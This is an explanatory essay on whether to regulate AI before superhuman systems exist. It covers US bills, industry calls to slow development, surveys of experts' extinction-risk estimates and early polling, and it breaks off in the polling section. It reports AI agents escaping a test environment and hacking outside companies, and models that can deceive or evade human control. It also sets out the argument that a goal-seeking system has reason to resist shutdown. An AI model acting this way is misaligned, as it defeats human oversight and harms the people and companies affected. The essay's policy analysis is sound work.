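# Regulating AI before superhuman systems arrive: expert disagreement, public opinion and the case for caution

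## What does it mean to regulate AI before superhuman systems arrive?

AI regulation is the set of laws and official checks that govern how companies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with products already in use. A newer dispute is whether governments should impose rules on AI companies now, before one of them builds a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, or wait until they know more about what such a system would do. Supporters of early rules fear a mistake that nobody could undo, while opponents doubt that a legislature can write sensible law for a technology it has never seen. Experts give very different estimates of the danger, most of the public wants tighter rules, and legislators have to decide without knowing who is right.

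### The terms

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies and politicians usually call it "superintelligence". Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) explains that word in much the same way, and includes scientific research and technological development among the fields where such AI would outperform humans. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not meet this definition, because it can only play chess.

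Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A rule for frontier AI therefore covers different models each year. Because nobody has a superhuman system to inspect, a rule meant to prevent or control one has to apply to current frontier models and the people training their successors.

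An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The second case includes a world where people survive but no longer decide anything that matters. Disasters that people would recover from don't count, even enormous ones like the one Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of in September 2026. He said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with the wrong goals might within six to twelve months build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

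Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Through this process, frontier AI could lead to superhuman AI in less time than a legislature needs to pass a law.

### Three different dangers

Amodei (2026) lists misuse, loss of control and economic disruption as separate dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but much of the public argument does not distinguish between them.

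Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a pathogen, and the AI does just what its user asks. That person may also be the AI's owner. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger because he expects AI to filter everything people read and hear, according to the Washington State broadcaster TVW.

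Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues something its makers did not want and they cannot stop or correct it. This can happen even if nobody intends harm. Most of the fear of superhuman AI is about loss of control, since a machine that outthinks its overseers may also outmanoeuvre them.

AI can disrupt society even when nobody uses it to commit crimes and every system follows its instructions. Many systems, each doing what its customers pay for, can together eliminate jobs or break institutions faster than people can adapt. The law firm CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned in July of a change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and come far more quickly.

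Different harms from AI need different remedies. Making a model refuse to discuss pathogens does not help someone who has lost a job to it, and a retraining fund will not stop a system that resists being switched off. Politicians easily blur these differences. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that people worry about their jobs, their privacy, their children's mental health and democracy. He also wants a ban on superhuman AI, but existing systems can cause every harm on his list, and the ban would leave them running.

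### From disclosure to prohibition

The measures on offer run from light to heavy:

- Disclosure obliges developers to publish their safety plans and test results and to report accidents.
- Outside audits oblige them to let independent experts check their models and their safety practices.
- Licensing forbids a developer to train or release a model above some level of capability without the government's permission.
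- A temporary pause stops work on more capable models until a fixed date, or until some condition holds.
- Prohibition forbids anyone to build or release superhuman AI, with no end date.

Real bills mix these approaches. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the American ones. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June with support from both parties, looks like a disclosure-and-audit bill. But it also includes a conditional pause, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems, which comes close to licensing. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence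 Act of September would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, and would permanently ban superhuman AI.

A ban has to define in law what it forbids, a problem that lighter measures mostly avoid. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, Sanders and Casar's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured computer systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Frontier models already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover products now on sale. If a system had to meet them all, a developer might legally build something far beyond human ability that lacked just one. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the related problem of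 how a regulator would decide at what point improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable.

"Tighter regulation" can therefore mean different things. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described raising the limits on its models' intelligence step by step as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent limit. Some critics of the industry want no new regulatory regime. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask from the left why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. A voter who tells a pollster that AI needs tighter rules could agree with any of these people, or could be thinking of electricity bills, since data centres have become a separate issue in American politics.

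### The argument for caution and the argument against it

The case for acting early has four steps, three premises and a conclusion.

1. Informed people disagree widely about whether superhuman AI would be catastrophic, and many of them give catastrophe a chance too large to ignore.
2. Nobody can show in time who is right.
3. The harm would be irreversible, while the cost of restraint is recoverable.
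4. So tighter rules should come first, and better evidence can loosen them later.

An article on the progressive news site Common Dreams illustrates the disagreement in the first premise. It reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, while the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk that superhuman AI is coming. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the point of the third premise by comparing the companies' project to Russian roulette in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report of early December.

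The argument does not settle how strict the rules should be. People who accept all four steps could still disagree about whether mandatory audits are enough or prohibition is needed. The chance of catastrophe in the first premise also depends on what developers and governments do, which is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating it as a fact of nature. An expert who says 10% may be assuming that governments will step in or that they will not, and the figure supports different policies in each case.

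Opponents of early regulation argue that estimates about superhuman systems are guesses, because nobody has observed one, and that governments that wait for better evidence can regulate real dangers rather than imagined ones. They also argue that early rules tend to work badly. One reason, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, is that definitions in today's bills may not fit future models, which will probably differ a good deal in capability and reliability. TVW reports that other sceptics think talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate harms and could lead to rules that favour large companies over smaller competitors. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises a further objection, that a pause makes matters worse because defences against misuse need hands-on experience.

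The two sides disagree most directly about the second premise, and Amodei's change of mind partly supports both. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he regards the 2023 open letter calling for a pause as premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. He likens studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he had changed his mind because the models had changed. Advocates of waiting expect better evidence to change informed observers' minds, as it did here. Yet some of that evidence came from attacks on real companies, and he now thinks little time remains. Further waiting may not make models easier to study, either. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models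 are harder to oversee and their reasons harder to understand.

Another objection to the third premise is that restraint also causes irreversible losses. Amodei, though he wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, a delay means that some people will die who could have been saved. Defenders of the premise have to reply that these losses, however grave, do not end humanity's chance to do better afterwards. Losing a race with a hostile power would be harder to dismiss as recoverable, and President Trump relies on that possibility more than on any other.

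### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

Most of the earlier pressure to slow AI development came from outside the companies, but on 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*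 by the blogger thezvi.

Companies that want to slow down need a government to enforce it because they face a prisoner's dilemma, as described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its competitors without reducing the danger. The letter also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. Sam Altman, its CEO, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of state AI safety laws called such incidents a warning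 shot.

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter, writing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models and that progress would still seem fast. The Indian Express sets out his three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, checking how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. He did not propose to stop training, and he wanted tight controls on chips for China so that a slowdown would not give China the lead.

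Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind publicly agreed. Others suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Wimbish and Dayen suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending investors' money. Even if they are right about the motive, they may be wrong about the risk. Their suspicion is a good reason for people outside the labs to check the labs' warnings.

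President Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as answering, "Whoever wins AI wins", and The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that he dismissed the insiders' warnings as a "HOAX". At an event with technology executives in September, he said that there would be a winner and a loser, that America was ahead of China, and that he wanted to keep it that way. He signed a voluntary safety accord with the companies that month but has continued to oppose mandatory rules. The reaction in China was also hostile. Alberto writes that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. That response weakens the hope of an early agreement between the two countries, but the plan included export controls against China,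 which might react differently to another offer.

The latest prominent warning came on 22 November from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who wrote that superhuman AI "is arriving" and that the choices of the next year would matter greatly. He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's Claude model. Common Dreams describes the proof as unverified. Wang argued that models no longer lack intelligence, only specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experiments, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He also attacked the industry for treating superhuman AI as a certainty that only needs to be made safe, and added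 the next day that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). But Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down, or that a government should make it do so.

### What the new Congress has promised

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Their many plans for AI do not yet form a single program. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and the law to state clearly that companies are responsible for harm their systems cause, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. She is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement,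 and may go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Representative Ted Lieu plans to require a working off-switch. Sanders, who called AI a national emergency in early December, intends to bring back his ban in January. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate, says his priorities include protecting people from higher electricity costs.

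The Associated Press lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency as the leading proposals, all of which are lighter measures than a ban. The House has a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. Lawmakers have not settled whether a federal law should override, or preempt, stricter state laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei opposes broad preemption and treats his five principles for legislation as a minimum.

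Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, so with every member voting they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to the routine bills that Congress must pass every year. He also said that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

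## How far do experts disagree, and why?

Several experts in 2026 put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 10%, the figure members of Congress will hear when they take up these bills, but they were not all estimating the same thing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% with no deadline and called the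 figure "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Each of these numbers is a subjective probability, meaning that it is based on someone's judgment of how likely an event is rather than on a measured frequency. Collecting thousands of them shows whether Hubinger and Hinton are typical of their field and how far apart informed people are, but it does not make any single estimate better founded.

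### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at the top AI conferences when AI will reach human-level ability and how good or bad the results will be. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" (AI Impacts, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 conference presenters in 2019, and the median answer to a similar question was 2% (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

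The much larger 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

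Answers varied with the wording. AI Impacts asked every respondent about "extremely bad" outcomes and gave each of them one of three further questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Limiting the question to the next 100 years did not change the median, which is odd, because the chance of something ever happening should be higher than the chance of it happening within a century, unless all the danger falls in that century. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more ranged from 38% on the "extremely bad" question to 51.4% on one of the others, according to a passage from the study quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. IFLScience mistakenly calls the 5% median a mean, and the two can differ widely.

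In the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or below and another quarter put it at 25% or above, according to the commentator Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a report on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, from 1,489 people. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but it ran the survey in December 2024, a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. Some respondents may have changed their minds since.

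Two claims come up in the policy debate. One is that the median researcher gives extinction a 10% chance, and the other is that a majority give it at least 10%. The second follows from the first, since a median of 10% means that at least half the respondents gave 10% or more. These figures support both claims for the people who answered in December 2024, but for only one of the four wordings used in 2023. Because the 2023 result depended on the wording, the apparent doubling from 5% to 10% is weak evidence that researchers became more worried between the two rounds.

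Both claims also leave out half of the question. A respondent who expects people to survive but lose control over their future could answer 10% and still consider extinction very unlikely. A fair summary of the latest round would be that the median researcher gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, and a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less.

### Tournaments and panels

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Filling in a survey takes a few minutes, but these participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and the institute offered them money for succeeding.

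The results appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, which most of the AI experts would have considered too low. This question covered only extinction and had a deadline, so its medians should be lower than those of AI Impacts even if the same people answered both questions.

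| Survey and date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 AI researchers | Similar to the above | 2% | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Four wordings, three on extinction or disempowerment | 5% on three, 10% on one | – |
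| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 1% to 25% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Near 0% to 1% |

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month. Its subject is the future capabilities, adoption and effects of AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its members disagree about these almost as sharply as others do about extinction. The most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). An Anthropic mathematician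 announced a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the proof holds up, the event came about a year after the panel made its forecast.

Experts on the LEAP panel estimated, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the "rapid" scenario for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger repeats it in that form. The two claims differ, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

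The 2026 round also gives some reason to doubt that superforecasters think extinction unlikely because they expect slow progress. Respondents estimated when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. This is only one benchmark, and the superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in 2022, but the results suggest that a person can expect fast progress in software and still think extinction improbable.

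*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds to the confusion about 10% because it sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rate it again. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The hijacked computer networks that Amodei warned about in September would qualify, although people would recover from them. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* puts this 10% beside Hinton's, and a reader could easily take the two for estimates of the same event.

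The Delphi panel also estimated that five risks would stay above 10% even if governments and companies adopted practical safeguards. These included weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. The panel did not agree on what to worry about most. When members named their three main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but it appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

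### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

Most of the researchers whom these surveys contact never reply. SMARTmania puts the response rate in December 2024 at about a tenth. If half of those who replied gave 10% or more, the survey records that view from only about one in twenty of the researchers contacted. Those who didn't reply might hold similar views, but worried people may be keener to answer questions about catastrophe, and busy people who find the subject silly may delete the email. A reader raised this objection in a comment on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results, when the response rate was about 15%. AI Impacts asked the question in four ways, which protects against misleading wording but doesn't show what the people who didn't reply think.

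Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bias starts earlier, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They see the same tendency among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has made existential risk one of its causes. They write that high estimates have become a way for people in AI safety to show commitment. These are reasons to suspect that the estimates are inflated, though they do not show by how much. Career choices can also bias researchers' estimates downward, since people convinced that the work could kill everyone might refuse to do it.

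A survey organiser's interests can shape the questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and they argue that demanding a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the 2023 survey's framing and reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

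O'Donovan and colleagues therefore asked a different, open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. Of these, 7.6% responded, and 4,260 answers entered the analysis. Only 3% named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs were each named much more often. The team separately counted answers about alignment and control, disempowerment or advanced AI in general. Adding all of these to existential risk gives about 10% at most.

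This result is compatible with the AI Impacts medians, though the two are often contrasted. A researcher can give existential catastrophe a 10% chance and still name misinformation as the top worry, because misinformation is already here. The result does undermine the impression that AI researchers mostly think about extinction, but the question measures priorities, so it reveals little about how likely they consider extinction. The sample is also limited, since more than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, the questionnaire was in English only, and the researchers who ran the survey assume some self-selection.

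Experts also disagree about who is closest to the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results fit an idea from the sociology of science, that the people who build a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. But few academics train frontier models, and several people who do are among the most alarmed. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has released 12. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half. Palisade admits that it found its subjects through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that it interviewed too many members of safety teams. The interviews show that such views exist inside the companies, but not how common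 they are.

Most of these people also have money at stake. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advises viewers of her interview to be suspicious because a lab pays her. It is hard to guess which way money biases them, because a frightening forecast can make the product seem powerful and impress investors, but it can also bring regulation. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Coxon, who had left his job, insisted that the fear inside the labs was not a marketing stunt.

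AI models have recently become another possible source of expert opinion, and researchers have already used models' answers in place of people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. But the models learned from human writing, very likely including articles about the 10% figure, so their agreement with it should not count as independent support.

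### What the best-known researchers believe

Hinton and his critics hold different kinds of positions, although a range of percentages makes them seem to sit towards opposite ends of a single scale.

Hinton told the BBC that people should obviously be cautious because they have never created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves and don't know what will happen. He thinks such a system would have countless ways to get rid of humanity, including computer viruses and engineered biological ones. His 10% figure is a rough expression of his view that the danger is too large to dismiss, and he would probably not defend it against 5% or 20%.

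Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun and chairs the International AI Safety Report, puts more weight on agency, the ability of AI systems to take actions as well as answer questions. According to International Business Times, he told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control are "on the horizon" and that deploying them is unacceptable. He has contrasted AI with climate change, which gave governments decades to respond.

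LeCun mainly fears centralised control of AI, so he could see a licensing system that left a few approved companies in charge as exactly what to avoid. He and Hinton could agree on how capable next year's models will be and still want opposite rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should not rely on numerical estimates of extinction risk. They don't object to such estimates as academic work, and they don't claim that the risk is zero. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. For example, if a government restricted open models, which anyone can download and run, companies and users would give up a real benefit and officials could justify the restriction only with a guess. They also see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase that O'Donovan and colleagues adopt for researchers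 who worry mainly about how people deploy AI and less about a potential superintelligence.

### Why argument has not settled it

Months of debate in the Persuasion Tournament changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Someone who has watched many predictions of upheaval fail may start with a low estimate of the risk and demand strong evidence to raise it. Another person may reason from the fate of species that met a more capable competitor. A new test result from a frontier model can leave both estimates unchanged, because the two people disagree about what it is evidence of.

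Lack of familiarity may explain part of the gap. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled machine-learning researchers have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. One such concept is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Researchers who have never encountered this argument have not considered and rejected it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, explaining the arguments should bring the estimates together, but the tournament suggests it probably would not. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

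Experts also disagree about whether these systems will exist. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Among those who consider AGI inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some of the disagreement may be about what the term means.

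More recent answers vary just as widely. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these researchers, 22.3% think AGI already exists, while 52.4% think reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough. With so small a sample, these shares could easily be ten points off, but even then they would not show a consensus.

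Experts also disagree about how easily an AI could kill people. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives the main example, an engineered virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing one. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, and that if this were easy, drug design would be too. Xing's objection is strong for an AI of roughly present ability but weaker for one that outperforms the best virologists, although even that system would need a laboratory, materials and time. So the two may disagree more about how capable the AI would be than about biology.

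Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a more general objection. She told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove, and that predictions of doom are not detailed enough for that. She is right that nobody can test extinction in advance, but some of the steps the predictions rely on can be tested, such as whether AI agents break out of their test environments or act against their instructions. OpenAI's agents did so in July, which confirmed one step of the argument but left the later ones open.

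Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the public can't learn whom to trust about the risk of extinction from AI by looking at forecasters' records, as it does in most fields. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of past accidents, and astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of small ones and the physics of impact. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory to work from. A good record in predicting elections is little help in judging their forecasts, because the skill may not carry over.

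Narayanan and Kapoor add a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability of every event. A second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Being 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. An expert who greatly overestimates the risk of rare disasters can therefore score very well. So can an expert who underestimates it, a point they leave out. Scoring rules do penalize anyone who calls an event impossible just before it happens, but they couldn't expose an expert who wrongly dismissed the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to check the scores.

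No institution has the job of working out what AI researchers agree on. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes gathering evidence from forming a consensus. He thinks the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts under Bengio, gathers evidence very well. He found no established process for forming a consensus, and he wants NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, to start one. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly, state their uncertainty on a fixed scale and record dissent. The United Nations has since formed a scientific panel on AI, whose role was still unclear when he wrote. Until such a body exists, the public will mostly hear from the experts with the most striking opinions. Even a consensus process could not supply the missing evidence, and it might end up reporting the same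 wide range of opinion in more careful language.

### Views on risk and views on rules

The surveys do not support inferring from these estimates whether an expert favours regulation. In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the experts were more optimistic about the technology than the public but also wanted more regulation.

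Their own respondents were even more optimistic, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But two-thirds said that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do, and more than 65% wanted limits on the text and images that companies may use for training. Hardly anyone in this group named extinction as the main worry, so existing harms are enough to produce demands for tighter rules.

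Opinion on the pace of development does not follow from opinion on risk either. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. One reason is that many of them are both very hopeful and seriously worried. Of all respondents, 68% thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, according to AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who consider AGI inevitable were more likely than others both to worry about existential risk and to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though these may be different people within the group. Still, belief in very powerful AI evidently leads some people to want development stopped and others to want it sped up.

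Support for slowing down seems substantial in the newest polls, which are also the smallest. Nearly four in ten researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Only 29% of all respondents expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be negative, so at least a tenth must want a slowdown without expecting a bad outcome. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may well be the same poll, with those who want a complete stop included, so it should not count as further evidence until someone shows that it is separate.

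People who fear the worst also disagree about which measures to support. Irving, whose estimate is one in two, thinks Amodei's call for a slower pace is too weak. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate their coordination problem and that any of them could simply stop. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic, thinks only real government oversight will be enough, while Nanda stays at DeepMind because he believes his work there directly lowers the risk.

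Experts also disagree about whether models should be openly released. Most of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought that advanced AI models should be open-source, although the survey did not define the term. Yet malicious use was the worry these researchers named most often, and banning publication of the most capable models would be among the more obvious ways to keep those models from criminals and terrorists.

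## What does the public want?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under tighter rules. They are much less sure who should write those rules, and pollsters have seldom asked what people would give up to have them. The most reliable polls draw respondents at random from the population. Cheaper polls use volunteers who sign up online, and who may differ from everyone else in ways that statistical weighting can't correct.

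### Slower, and with tighter rules

The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults, mostly from a randomly recruited panel, from 24 to 28 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too quickly".

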